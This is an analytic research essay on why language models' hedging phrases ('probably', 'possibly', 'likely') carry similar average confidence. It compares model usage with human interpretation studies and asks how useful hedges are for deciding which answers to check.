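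Phrases that a model produces on request can still carry information. Among the answers that Zhou and colleagues collected, those that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, and those that expressed uncertainty were right 32% of the time. Making hedges optional doesn't guarantee that they closely match the model's confidence, as Yona and colleagues showed in 2024.

The direct check is to ask the same questions with three prompts: one that doesn't mention hedging, one that asks for a hedge only when the model is unsure, and one that always requires a hedge. If the gap between "probably" and "possibly" is much wider when hedging is optional than when it is required, the requirement was obscuring the difference. Liu and Cohan's comparison of two prompts can't test this, because both require a hedged answer. But adding one sentence about the model's self-awareness lowered the CV in all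 four models they tried, which shows that the prompt's wording matters.

### Measurement: mixed questions

Liu and Cohan calculate the CV within each dataset, so differences between datasets can't affect it. But some of the datasets, such as MMLU, SuperGLUE and SelfAware, are themselves mixtures.

Combining subjects can narrow the gap between two phrases if the model uses the weaker one more often in easier subjects. Suppose "probably" averages 0.9 in an easy subject and 0.6 in a hard one, while "possibly" averages 0.7 and 0.4, so the gap is 0.20 in both. If three quarters of the "possibly" sentences come from the easy subject and three quarters of the "probably" sentences come from the hard one, the combined averages are 0.68 for "probably" and 0.63 for "possibly", and the gap falls to 0.05. If the pattern of use were reversed, the gap would widen.

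Mixing subjects makes the two phrases harder to tell apart, even when the model uses both equally in each subject. The gap stays at 0.20, but the scores for each phrase are more spread out. If each phrase's scores within a subject follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10, the AUROC for the two phrases is 0.92 in either subject and 0.77 in the mixture.

An average can mix different phrases as well as different questions. For example, Liu and Cohan's merging step turns both "appears to likely" and "appears to probably" into "appears to".

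One can check for these effects with the existing answers by recalculating the gaps within each subject of MMLU, or each part of SuperGLUE, and averaging them. Wider gaps would mean that mixing had hidden some of the separation. Mixing is unlikely to be the main cause, since the phrases also crowd together on PopQA, where the questions follow only a few patterns.

### The model: habitual use

People often say "I think" out of habit, and a language model may have similar tendencies. It might start most answers about authors with "likely" because that wording is common in its training text or in its previous answers, however sure it is of the author. If some uses of a phrase are habitual and others reflect confidence, the habitual ones pull the phrase's average towards the overall mean:

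measured average = (1 − *h*) × true level + *h* × overall mean.

Here *h* is the share of a phrase's uses that are habitual, meaning the model uses the phrase regardless of its confidence. The phrase's true level is the model's average confidence when it uses the phrase deliberately. Suppose the true levels are 0.9 for "probably", 0.7 for "perhaps" and 0.5 for "possibly", the overall mean confidence is 0.8, and *h* is 0.7 for each phrase.

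| Phrase | True level | Contribution of deliberate uses | Contribution of habitual uses | Measured average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably" | 0.9 | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.83 |
| "Perhaps" | 0.7 | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.77 |
| "Possibly" | 0.5 | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.71 |

The gap between "probably" and "possibly" shrinks from 0.40 to 0.12, and the CV falls from 0.23 to 0.06. The order of the phrases stays the same, but the differences are now small enough that sampling error or a different dataset could change it. A model could therefore use a sensible scale for almost a third of its answers and still appear to have hardly any scale.

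The averages alone can't show whether a model uses these phrases out of habit, because a model with no such habit and true confidence levels of 0.83, 0.77 and 0.71 would produce the same averages. The individual scores might show the difference. If the model has no habit, its scores for "possibly" may cluster around 0.71. If 70% of its uses are habitual, most of the scores will be distributed like those of the whole dataset, with a smaller group around 0.5.

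Another check is to count how often the model uses each phrase at a given level of confidence. The example would produce an overall mean of 0.8 if the model used "probably" for 60% of its answers and the other two phrases for 30% and 10%. Habitual uses of "probably" would then make up 42% of all answers (70% of 60%), so the word should appear in at least about 42% of the answers at every level of confidence, including the lowest. If it almost disappears when repeated answers disagree, habit can't be that strong.

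Liu and Cohan suggest that models use high-average phrases automatically and reserve low-average ones for real doubt. Part of their evidence is that in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B, phrases with higher averages have a larger gap between the sentence's internal confidence and its decisiveness. Answers whose wording fits the model's confidence poorly also tend to contain high-average phrases.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because compulsory hedging would produce the same pattern. Liu and Cohan's scoring gives "probably" a decisiveness of 0.68. The gap between that score and the model's internal confidence is 0.02 when the confidence is 0.70 and 0.32 when it is 1.00. Any hedge on an answer the model is sure of creates a large gap and raises the phrase's average. That would be true even if the model chose its phrases carefully from its own scale, on which "probably" meant near certainty.

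If a model uses a phrase purely out of habit, the phrase's average should equal the overall mean on every dataset. It would rise on easy datasets and fall on hard ones, as phrase averages do in many of the models that Liu and Cohan tested. But a deliberate scale that shifted from task to task could produce the same rise and fall, so a convincing test would have to compare each phrase's average with the overall mean for the same dataset.

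A small experiment by Zhang and colleagues hints that GPT-4.1 nano chose confidence labels out of habit. The model labeled its answers "very confident", "moderately confident" or "uncertain". The labels had an entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spread its choices, of 0.44, whereas equal use of the three would give at least 1.10. The model must therefore have used one label for most of its answers. It might have been equally sure of them all, but scores from 0 to 10 seemed to contain more information than the labels. In a vote over 16 answers to each question, accuracy was 73% without weights, 75% when weighted by the labels and 78% when weighted by the scores.

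### The model: hedging before answering

A language model writes its answer one piece at a time. In "It is likely that the author was Borges", it writes "likely" before the name. If it can only assess an answer after producing it, it has to choose the hedging phrase based on a rough estimate of how hard the question is.

Some evidence suggests that models assess their confidence after answering. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked models to state their confidence as a number or category, and traced the process by altering internal activity and blocking connections between parts of the text. They found that a model gathers information about its confidence from the words of the answer, stores it at the first position after the answer, and retrieves it when asked to state its confidence. A hedging phrase at the start of a sentence can't draw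 on information that is stored later.

Some information about confidence is available before the model answers, however. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* used probes to predict a model's confidence from its internal activity just before it answered a multiple-choice question. The probes explained 39% of the variation in the confidence it later stated and 58% of the variation in a calibrated measure of confidence. Just before the model saw the answer options, they explained almost none of either. Once it has seen the options, a model can apparently compare them before it answers, which it can't do in the same way on an open question such as who wrote a book.

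The position of the phrase can't be the only cause. In Jiayu Liu and colleagues' study, the models chose a phrase after answering, and the CV for accuracy was just as low. A cleaner test would have the same model answer the same questions in two formats, "Probably Borges" and "Borges, probably", and compare the averages for each phrase. The two formats might produce slightly different answers, so each would need its own set of repeated answers.

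Models that reason at length before replying may not have this problem, because they can propose an answer and examine it before wording the reply. Liu and Cohan turned reasoning off or, where they couldn't, used the lowest setting, so their results provide little evidence about such models when they reason at length. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that confidence plays a part in their reasoning. It identified an internal pattern from the models' stated confidence and found that this pattern was related to whether they committed to a proposed answer.

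### The model: chance among near-synonyms

At a temperature above zero, a model chooses its words partly at random. "Probably" and "likely" fit most of the same sentences, so chance may largely determine which one appears.

Random choice can hide a preference that depends on confidence. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of sentences with confidences of 0.9 and 0.5, and the model's probabilities for three phrases are as follows.

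| Phrase | Probability at confidence 0.9 | Probability at confidence 0.5 | Phrase average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably" | 50% | 30% | 0.75 |
| "Likely" | 40% | 40% | 0.70 |
| "Possibly" | 10% | 30% | 0.60 |

The model is three times as likely to write "possibly" when it is less sure, but the averages differ by only 0.15. If it always wrote its most probable phrase, it would use "probably" for every sentence at 0.9 confidence and "likely" for every sentence at 0.5. The averages would then differ by 0.40, but "possibly" would never appear.

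Liu and Cohan list the effect of temperature as an open question. One test is to generate the original answers at a temperature of zero and the 20 repeated answers at the usual temperature, since the repeated answers have to vary. If the averages then spread out, random choice caused some of the crowding. Where a developer reveals the model's probabilities, a better test is to record the probability of each phrase directly and see how it changes with confidence.

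The averages for "probably" and "likely" in Qwen3-32B are nearly identical, and a good explanation is that the model picks between these near-synonyms by chance, which needn't count as a fault. Chance would not explain a small gap between "probably" and "possibly" as well, since they differ more in meaning, unless the model uses even those two interchangeably.

### The model: politeness and imitation

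Writers sometimes hedge claims they are sure of. A reviewer might write "this could perhaps be clearer" about a paragraph that is plainly confusing. Terranova and colleagues cite linguistic research showing that Japanese speakers use weakening expressions to avoid sounding too assertive. When a model is trained on such text, some of its examples of "perhaps" come from writers who had no doubt, so the word becomes a less reliable sign of doubt.

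There is little evidence that politeness affects phrase averages. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports earlier results suggesting that models' stated confidence imitates the language in their training text rather than reflecting their actual uncertainty. If so, politeness could affect the averages, but these results don't show that it does. There is also little reason for tact when answering trivia questions.

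A more direct test is to change the social setting while keeping the facts the same. Zhang and colleagues put criticism, approval or irrelevant text before their questions. All three raised the confidence that models reported and weakened its relation to their internal confidence. Telling the models to reflect their internal probabilities made no significant difference. The models gave numerical ratings, but the same experiment would work with hedging phrases. For instance, the user could mention a mistaken belief before asking the question. If the model then hedged more while its repeated answers stayed the same, tact would be a likely reason.

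### The model: training and rater preferences

Developers usually train a chatbot on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that score well. Zhou and colleagues looked for a bias against uncertainty at each of these stages in models from 2023 and earlier.

In the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 families, the base models used more expressions of uncertainty than of certainty, while the models trained on human preferences used more expressions of certainty. Zhou and colleagues then used an open reward model to score the openings of answers, such as "I think it's", to questions about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of uncertainty −1.86. Human raters showed a much milder bias against uncertainty in the preference data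 used to train that reward model. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of the answers they rejected and 4.47% of those they chose.

This is a good explanation for why the chatbots of that time seldom hedged, but it doesn't directly explain why their phrases would have similar averages. A penalty on every hedge might even separate hedged answers from unhedged ones more clearly, if the model hedged only when its confidence was lowest. Crowding would be more likely if training discouraged hedges in general and never rewarded choosing the right one. Training would then make "possibly" rarer without teaching the model to use it at a different level of confidence from "probably".

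Later comparisons of base and instruction-tuned models used newer models and partly disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that tuned models' ratings had a larger calibration error (0.29 compared with 0.19), although their correlation with internal confidence was, if anything, slightly higher (0.17 compared with 0.12). Terranova and colleagues found that tuning generally improved the calibration of confidence stated in words or percentages but worsened the calibration of internal measures. The prompts may explain some of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues showed their base models two worked examples, and found elsewhere that the scores in such examples strongly affect the spread of a model's ratings.

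There is more agreement that small tuned models tend to state very high confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not their answers are right.

None of these comparisons measured the average confidence behind individual phrases, and Liu and Cohan tested only models trained on human feedback. The missing test is to calculate each phrase's average confidence in the base and tuned versions of one open model, using the same worked examples in both prompts. Wider gaps between the phrases' averages in the base version would point to training as a cause.

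### The model: a weak link between doubt and wording

Habit, chance or training could each keep a model's information about its own uncertainty from having much effect on its wording. Researchers have looked for that information in models' internal activity.

In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected questions that a model answered with the most and the least expressed uncertainty. For each group, they averaged the model's internal activity at the last word of each question, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in the model's internal space. Adding this direction to the model's activity made its answers more hesitant, and subtracting it made them more assertive. The paper's proposed remedy for hallucinations relies on this effect. Directions from three datasets were very similar, so the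 model seems to have a general control for how uncertain it sounds.

Ji and colleagues then compared expressed uncertainty with semantic entropy, a measure of how widely a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. The table gives the correlation for each model and dataset and, in brackets, the share of questions the model refused to answer.

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
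| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 (5%) | 0.38 (9%) | 0.05 (43%) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 (2%) | 0.24 (6%) | 0.15 (15%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.57 (4%) | 0.31 (8%) | 0.08 (37%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 (1%) | 0.49 (4%) | 0.59 (14%) |

Refusals make the link between expressed uncertainty and semantic entropy look weaker than it is. If a model always answers "I don't know", its expressed uncertainty is high, but its semantic entropy is low because the answers all mean the same thing. This probably explains much of the near-zero correlation for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on PopQA. It is less likely to explain Mistral 7B's correlation of 0.24 on NQ-Open, where refusals were uncommon.

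A correlation of this size is enough to crowd the averages together. Suppose that the model's confidence rises linearly with the strength of the wording and has a standard deviation of 0.25. Two phrases two standard deviations apart in strength would then differ in average confidence by 2 × 0.25 × the correlation. That gap would be 0.50 with a perfect correlation, 0.17 with a correlation of 0.34 (the average for Llama 3.1 8B over the three datasets), and 0.30 with a correlation of 0.60 (the average for the 70B model).

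The single direction doesn't by itself explain the crowding, because a model could use different phrases at different points along it. But Ji and colleagues note that answers expressing uncertainty without refusing were rare in the models' original output. The direction may therefore mainly separate answers from refusals, and it is unclear how much it relates to the choice between "probably" and "possibly".

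Work from 2026 also suggests that models represent their likely accuracy partly separately from the confidence they state. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) trained one probe on Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy and another on its stated confidence, and concluded that the base model probably represents the two separately. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, internal activity likewise predicted stated and calibrated confidence largely independently of each other. Kumaran and colleagues found that the information a model stores after its answer predicts its stated confidence better than the probabilities of the answer's words do, so stated confidence reflects more than the answer's fluency.

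*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) followed a 318-million-parameter model of classical Chinese through its training and found an internal signal of uncertainty that never showed in its wording without prompting. Larger chatbots do hedge, but in most other studies of model internals, the models were asked for a rating or category, so a spontaneous "possibly" may not draw on the same information.

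With an open model, researchers can test this directly by training a probe to predict sampling consistency from the model's activity just before it writes a hedging phrase. If the probe separates high-confidence answers from low-confidence ones but the phrases don't, the model has the information and isn't using it to choose its words. If the probe fails too, the model's activity may not yet encode its confidence at that point, and the next test would be to put the phrase after the answer.

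## How people use and read the same phrases

Human usage is the natural comparison for judging whether a model's hedging phrases differ enough in confidence, since models learned these phrases from human text and mostly write for human readers. But people treat some of the phrases as near-synonyms and disagree widely about what others mean.

### The human scale

Duan and colleagues pooled published human ratings of 115 phrases from studies in psychology and decision science. Where a study reported only a range, they took the midpoint of the middle half of its answers, and they converted one set of ratings from a seven-point confidence scale. These are some of the results:

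| Phrase | Pooled value | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| "Almost certain" | 0.92 | 782 |
| "Very likely" | 0.85 | 1,079 |
| "Probable" | 0.68 | 2,311 |
| "Likely" | 0.66 | 2,227 |
| "Perhaps" | 0.48 | 474 |
| "Possible" | 0.46 | 2,663 |
| "Maybe" | 0.45 | 670 |
| "Possibly" | 0.38 | 447 |
| "Uncertain" | 0.36 | 1,402 |

"Probable" and "likely" are only 0.03 apart, so a model that uses "probably" and "likely" interchangeably uses them roughly as people do. The same is true of "perhaps", "possible" and "maybe". It is fair to expect a gap between these two groups, and between each group and "almost certain".

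The table has no entry for "probably", but if it means the same as "probable", people rate it about 0.30 higher than "possibly". For Qwen3-32B, the median gap between "probably" and "possibly" over Liu and Cohan's 11 datasets is 0.09. The gap exceeds 0.30 only on HaluEval and WNLI, the two sets of yes-or-no questions.

The contrast between language models and people looks much smaller when measured by CV. Someone whose averages for "probable", "likely", "possible" and "possibly" matched the table would have a CV of 0.23, barely above the 0.20 that both phrase-by-phrase studies found for language models. Adding "almost certain", "very likely" and "uncertain" would raise that person's CV to 0.34. A CV of 0.20 is therefore weak evidence that a model separates its phrases less than people do, unless the model used a wide range of phrases.

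The pooled value for "possibly" is less reliable than the others. One of Duan and colleagues' sources, a meta-analysis of 21 articles by Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022), *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, gives "reasonably possible" an average of 62%, but Duan and colleagues list it as 0.50. Their table lists the same number of ratings, 447, for each of 12 entries, including "reasonably possible" and "possibly", which suggests that these entries come from the meta-analysis alone. If one of them is 12 points off, "possibly" could be off too. If "possibly" means the same as "possible", the gap between it and "probable" is 0.22, not 0.30.

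### Groups agree more than readers do

Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, compared average interpretations of 52 expressions across 20 studies, whose participants were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly, even though the questions and instructions differed. "Possible" was an exception because it meant distinctly different things to different people.

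Vogel and colleagues found statistically significant differences between studies for 29 of their 35 phrases. This is consistent with the earlier result, because a modest difference can be statistically significant when the studies are large enough. Both papers support using the averages as a rough common scale.

Individual readers differ much more. In Mosteller and Youtz's data, the median interpretation of "possible" was 38.5%, and the middle half of the answers ran from about 17% to 60%. Ulmer and colleagues cite a wider range of 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%, but their figures combine that study with a later one about how people use the word. The 17% seems to be Mosteller and Youtz's lower quartile, so a quarter of their participants would have answered even lower. Vogel and colleagues cite a study in which interpretations of "likely" also varied widely, from 50% to 95%.

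Publishing an official scale isn't enough to make readers interpret phrases as intended, but including the numbers in the text helps. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested a scale that US intelligence agencies use. Interpretations matched the scale 32% of the time when readers saw only the phrases, and 66% when the text also gave the numbers in brackets.

Much of this disagreement is between people who each interpret the phrases consistently. *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms* (Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues, 1986) reports large but stable differences between individuals' interpretations.

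A single model is more like one speaker than a crowd, so it should be compared with one person, and disagreement among people doesn't justify overlap between phrases within one model's answers. Suppose everyone places "probably" exactly 0.25 above "possibly", but each person's whole scale is shifted up or down, with a standard deviation of 0.20 across people. Each person then separates the two words perfectly, but comparing one random person's "probably" with another's "possibly" gives an AUROC of only about 0.81.

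### Context changes the numbers

The same person may also read a phrase differently in different settings. Budescu and Wallsten's review *Processing Linguistic Probabilities* (1995) argues that any theory of how people handle uncertain information must take account of the type of event and the purpose of the task.

How people read a phrase depends partly on how common the event is. In *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986) had weather forecasters judge statements about medical situations, and had students judge pairs of forecasts that differed only in the event's prior probability. They report that a higher prior probability strongly raised the chance people took "possible" and stronger terms to mean. For example, "It's possible that it will snow" suggests a higher chance in January than in May. Severity also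 matters. Ulmer and colleagues describe a study in which people took "possible" to mean a higher chance for deafness than for insomnia, although the conditions were equally prevalent.

Specialists can interpret a phrase very differently from most people. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less when it described triggering an avalanche. The lowest estimate was 8 slopes in 100. One suggested reason is that some forecasters consider even a 10% chance of an avalanche high.

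"Likely" can also mean something closer to "typical". *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes experiments in which people saw that batteries lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. They chose 2.5 hours as a "likely" duration, even though the chance of that exact duration may be far below 50%.

These effects make some of the models' behaviour look less strange. If a book could be by any of ten authors, a model might call the best candidate "likely" with an internal confidence of only 0.30, and a person might well do the same. And if people read "possible" as a higher probability for common events, we shouldn't expect a model's average for a phrase to be identical on easy and hard questions.

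But a shifting scale only works if the reader can follow the shift. People can usually do this with a snow forecast because they have some idea of how common snow is. A person who asks a chatbot about an obscure film has little idea how often it is right about such films, so they can't tell whether its "possibly" means 0.86, as on SciQ, or 0.50, as on PopQA.

### Readers in seven languages

Most of this research is on English, but Terranova and colleagues studied how people interpreted hedged answers in seven languages. GPT-5 mini wrote answers to multiple-choice questions at four intended levels of confidence (lowest, low, moderate and high), and native speakers rated 80 answers in each language. They estimated the AI's apparent confidence in each answer as a range, from the lowest to the highest chance of being correct, and disregarded whether they knew the answer themselves.

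| Language | Annotators kept | Mean lower bound | Mean upper bound | Answers with split readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 14% |
| French | 10 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 5% |
| German | 10 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 4% |
| Italian | 10 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 14% |
| Japanese | 9 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 25% |
| Chinese | 8 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 1% |
| Hindi | 7 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 13% |

In a split reading, the annotators' intervals form two groups that don't overlap. Most of the English and Italian splits came from a single dissenting annotator. In eight of the 20 Japanese splits, at least two annotators were in the smaller group. Some of these answers contained two hedges, such as "I can't assert it, but it may be a", and the annotators seemed to disagree about whether a double hedge means almost no confidence or moderate doubt.

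Even a single annotator's interval was between 0.22 and 0.29 wide on average. That is about as wide as the gap between "probable" and "possible" in Duan and colleagues' table, so most readers don't have an exact number in mind.

Terranova and colleagues therefore represent each answer by a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, instead of a single value. They choose the curve that maximises

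Σ log(share of the curve between annotator *i*'s lower and upper bounds).

If every annotator's interval includes 0.70, the formula gives the best possible score to a very narrow curve around 0.70, however wide the intervals are. The width of the fitted curve therefore mainly reflects disagreement between annotators rather than the vagueness each one reported. The raw intervals, which are in the published dataset, are a better source for studying that vagueness.

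The languages differed significantly at all four levels, and most strongly at the lowest and highest. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values to the least confident answers, and Japanese speakers gave lower values to the most confident ones. (The table of pairwise differences has English and German above Italian and Hindi at the second-lowest level. This is probably a misprint, because the same row has Italian and Hindi above Japanese and Chinese but doesn't count English and German as differing from those two languages, which they would have to if both statements were true.)

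It is less clear that speakers of different languages read equivalent phrases differently. GPT-5 mini wrote the answers separately in each language, so its "lowest confidence" Italian may simply be more confident than its "lowest confidence" German. The study also excluded annotators who gave very low values to highly confident answers or high values to doubtful ones. This is a sensible check for carelessness, but it also removes some real disagreement. The results are good evidence that a developer can't apply English values to a model's Italian or Japanese answers, but weaker evidence of why the values differ.

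### Knowing a phrase and choosing it

Most of the human studies ask people what a phrase means. Van Tiel, Sauerland and Franke (2022), in *Meaning and Use in the Expression of Estimative Probability*, warn that this may lead participants to draw artificial distinctions between the phrases. They instead studied use by showing 255 people pictures of vases containing 100 red and black marbles and asking them to complete the sentence "If you randomly take a marble from this vase, ______ that it is red" without using numbers.

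People used each common phrase most often in one region of the scale and gradually less often on either side. One explanation is that the phrases have fuzzy meanings. Another is that each phrase has a simple cut-off, so "it is possible" is true whenever the probability is above zero, but speakers avoid it at 95% because a stronger phrase would be more informative.

van Tiel and colleagues built statistical models of both explanations and tested them on participants whose answers they had held back. The cut-off explanation predicted the answers about as well as fuzzy meanings did, provided that speakers tended to choose informative phrases. Without that tendency, it did much worse.

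Without this tendency, a language model's phrases would have similar average confidence levels even if the model had learned the cut-off for each phrase. Suppose that 60% of its answers have an internal confidence of 0.95, 20% have 0.70 and 20% have 0.30. It can use "probably" for any confidence above 0.50 and "possibly" for any confidence above zero.

- If it always chooses the stronger phrase that fits, "probably" averages 0.89 and "possibly" averages 0.30.
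- If it chooses at random between the phrases that fit, "probably" still averages 0.89, but "possibly" rises to 0.69.

The second pair of averages is fairly close to Qwen3-32B's overall figures of 0.83 and 0.68. That doesn't show Qwen3-32B works this way, since habit or compulsory hedging could produce the same numbers. But van Tiel and colleagues' model has a parameter for how strongly speakers favour informative phrases, and researchers could estimate that parameter for a language model from its hedges and internal confidence.

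Language models do seem to know roughly what the phrases mean to people. Tao and colleagues asked several models to put a number on the confidence expressed in hedged sentences, and compared the results with average human ratings from 0 to 100. With a direct prompt, GPT-5 had a typical error of about 14 points and GPT-4o mini about 19. (These are the square roots of the mean squared errors that Tao and colleagues report.)

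Language models can also word a sentence to convey a given level of confidence. Tao and colleagues had models write sentences at five levels, from complete uncertainty to high confidence, and assigned the levels evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. They then trained a small program to predict these values from the sentences. Its predictions typically differed from human ratings by only about 9 points, so the levels the models aimed for must have been close to what people perceived.

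The human ratings in this test vary less than real readers' ratings would. Tao and colleagues discarded any rating more than one standard deviation from the average that their most careful raters gave for the intended level. They kept only about a quarter of the 50,000 ratings. If everyone's ratings had followed the same bell curve as the careful raters' ratings, they would have kept about two thirds. The errors of 9 and 14 points therefore measure distance from a consensus that many of the original raters didn't share.

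Models also interpret hedges imperfectly in ways that the average error doesn't show. According to Tao and colleagues, Belém and colleagues (2024) found that the numbers models give to hedges are highly sensitive to the models' prior beliefs. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2026), whom Terranova and colleagues cite, also found that models can depart from human expectations.

Even so, how models read hedging phrases differs greatly from how they use them. GPT-5 can place a hedged sentence within about 14 points of the human average, but in Liu and Cohan's data the order of its own hedging phrases had an average correlation of only 0.33 between datasets. Ulmer and colleagues found that five commercial models' use of strengthening and weakening phrases ranged from perfect agreement with correctness to a negative correlation, depending on the conversation and subject.

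A model that can read "possibly" as a low level of confidence, and can write a low-confidence sentence on request, has the vocabulary it needs, so a poor grasp of the words is unlikely to be the main cause of the crowding. The problem is more likely to be in how the model converts its internal confidence to a level, or that it chooses phrases without using that confidence at all. Giving such a model a list of definitions may therefore not help much.

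The comparison isn't quite fair, though. Asking a model what "probably" means gives it a single, explicit task and encourages it to contrast the word with others, which is the problem van Tiel and colleagues raise for human participants. A closer comparison would give a model the marble task and state the number of red marbles in the prompt. If the model's phrases were well separated on that task but not on factual questions, the difficulty would have to be in assessing its own confidence or in using that assessment.

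### Scoring phrases by their human meaning

Faithfulness scores measure how closely the decisiveness a reader would see in a response matches the model's internal confidence. Asking people to judge every response would be slow, so Yona, Aharoni and Geva had a language model estimate decisiveness, as Ji and colleagues later did.

Tao and colleagues object that Yona and colleagues validated this step on only 18 phrases, far fewer than people use in conversation. When they applied the decisiveness prompt to their own, more varied sentences, the typical error was about 17 points with GPT-5 and 20 with GPT-5 mini. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, a typical error of 17 points would lower a perfectly faithful model's score from 1 to about 0.87.

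Disagreement among readers also limits the score. A model that says "possible" when its internal confidence is 0.385 is perfectly faithful by Mosteller and Youtz's median, but half of their participants took the word to mean a probability more than about 0.21 higher or lower than that.

More seriously, a model can get a respectable score even if its phrases don't carry different levels of confidence. The table below shows four invented models whose internal confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1. In this example, readers take an unhedged answer to mean a confidence of 1.00, "probably" to mean 0.68 and "possibly" to mean 0.38.

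| What the model writes | Faithfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Never hedges | 0.50 | None |
| Always "probably" | 0.72 | None |
| "Probably" above 0.50, "possibly" below | 0.85 | Complete |
| "Possibly" above 0.50, "probably" below | 0.60 | Complete, but reversed |

A model that always writes "probably" has an average difference of (0.68² + 0.32²) / 2 = 0.28 and so scores 0.72. The usual baseline of 0.50 for a model that ignores its confidence therefore applies only if the model never hedges. On these assumptions, a model that wrote "probably" before every answer would score above the 0.50 to 0.70 typical of leading models in spring 2026.

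A faithfulness score is still useful for its original purpose of detecting models that mislead readers. To show that a model's wording follows its confidence, a study should also report the score after shuffling the model's hedges among its answers. If shuffling barely lowers the score, the score comes from hedging about the right amount overall rather than from hedging the right answers.

### Whose meaning should count?

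Researchers disagree about whether a model's phrases should match human meanings or only be consistent with one another. Ulmer and colleagues favor matching human meanings. They argue that machines must imitate human language to some degree for their expressions of doubt to be intuitive and trustworthy, an approach they call "anthropomimetic uncertainty". Terranova and colleagues also want models to express uncertainty in line with how users interpret it.

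By contrast, Jiayu Liu and colleagues point out that people themselves disagree about what hedging phrases mean. Duan and colleagues argue that the numerical values people assign to these phrases can't be transferred directly to models. Their comparison of GPT-4o with people is weak evidence for this because the GPT-4o values look like rescaled ranks.

Because people disagree about what hedging phrases mean, there is good reason not to tie each phrase to an exact probability. If the middle half of readers' estimates for "possible" runs from 17% to 60%, it makes no sense to penalise a model for using the word for a 45% chance instead of a 40% chance. The disagreement is a much weaker reason to reject human meanings altogether, because hardly anyone takes "possibly" to be stronger than "almost certain".

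People also agree more about the order of the phrases than about their numerical values. Vogel and colleagues cite a study in which British, Greek and Malaysian participants ranked 23 phrases in a fairly stable order but gave them considerably different values. It would therefore be reasonable to expect a model that writes for the public to follow the human order, keep clear gaps between groups such as "probably/likely" and "perhaps/possibly", and use each phrase at a level of confidence most readers would accept.

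Qwen3-32B partly meets this standard. Its "probably" and "likely" are almost equal, as they are for people, and its "might" and "possibly" usually come lowest. Its levels are the bigger problem, because "possibly" averages 0.68 over the 11 datasets, which is what people understand by "probable".

Matching how people interpret hedging phrases is a better goal for a language model than copying how they use them. Ulmer and colleagues describe evidence that speakers hedge to be polite, to avoid blame, and more often with people of higher status. A model that imitated all of these habits would seem more human but give readers less information.

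If a model uses hedging phrases consistently, a program can interpret them using a record of the confidence level each phrase stands for. People would need a separate dictionary for every model, and a new one whenever a developer changed the model. They might also need one for each subject, because the phrase averages vary so much between datasets.

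## Using the phrases to decide which answers to trust

Using a model's hedging phrases to decide which answers to trust requires a record of how often answers with those phrases have been correct. The simplest record only separates hedged answers from unhedged ones. A more detailed one sorts the phrases into two or three bands, and the most detailed gives each phrase its own accuracy rate. Each added level of detail requires more labelled answers and stronger evidence that the phrases differ in reliability. Without that evidence, another signal, such as repeated sampling, may be a better guide.

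### What a narrow band can do

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, half with "probably" and half with "possibly", and a user has time to check 500. Checking 500 at random would catch half the errors on average, but the user could instead check all the "possibly" answers. The table shows the result if the answers with each phrase are as accurate as Qwen3-32B's average confidence for that phrase in Liu and Cohan.

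| | PopQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|
| Averages for "probably" and "possibly" | 0.66 and 0.50 | 0.96 and 0.86 |
| Errors among 500 "probably" answers | 170 | 20 |
| Errors among 500 "possibly" answers | 250 | 70 |
| Share of errors caught | 60% | 78% |
| Errors caught beyond random checking | 40 | 25 |

The averages are closer together on SciQ, yet checking the "possibly" answers catches a larger share of the errors there. When the two phrases are equally common, the share caught is

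error rate of "possibly" / (error rate of "probably" + error rate of "possibly").

How useful the phrases are for deciding which answers to trust depends on the ratio of their error rates. "Possibly" answers are wrong 3.5 times as often as "probably" answers on SciQ, but about 1.5 times as often on PopQA. When confidence is high, a small difference in confidence can mean a large relative difference in error rates.

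The unchecked answers aren't necessarily safe. On PopQA, 34% of them would still be wrong, compared with 4% on SciQ.

Several things could change these results:

- The model's confidence may exceed its accuracy. If both phrases were right 10 percentage points less often than their averages suggest, the share caught on SciQ would fall from 78% to 63%. On PopQA it would barely change, from 60% to 58%.
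- The phrases may not be equally common. If only 100 of the 1,000 SciQ answers contained "possibly", checking them would catch 28% of the errors. That is still much better than the 10% that 100 random checks would catch, but most errors would get through.
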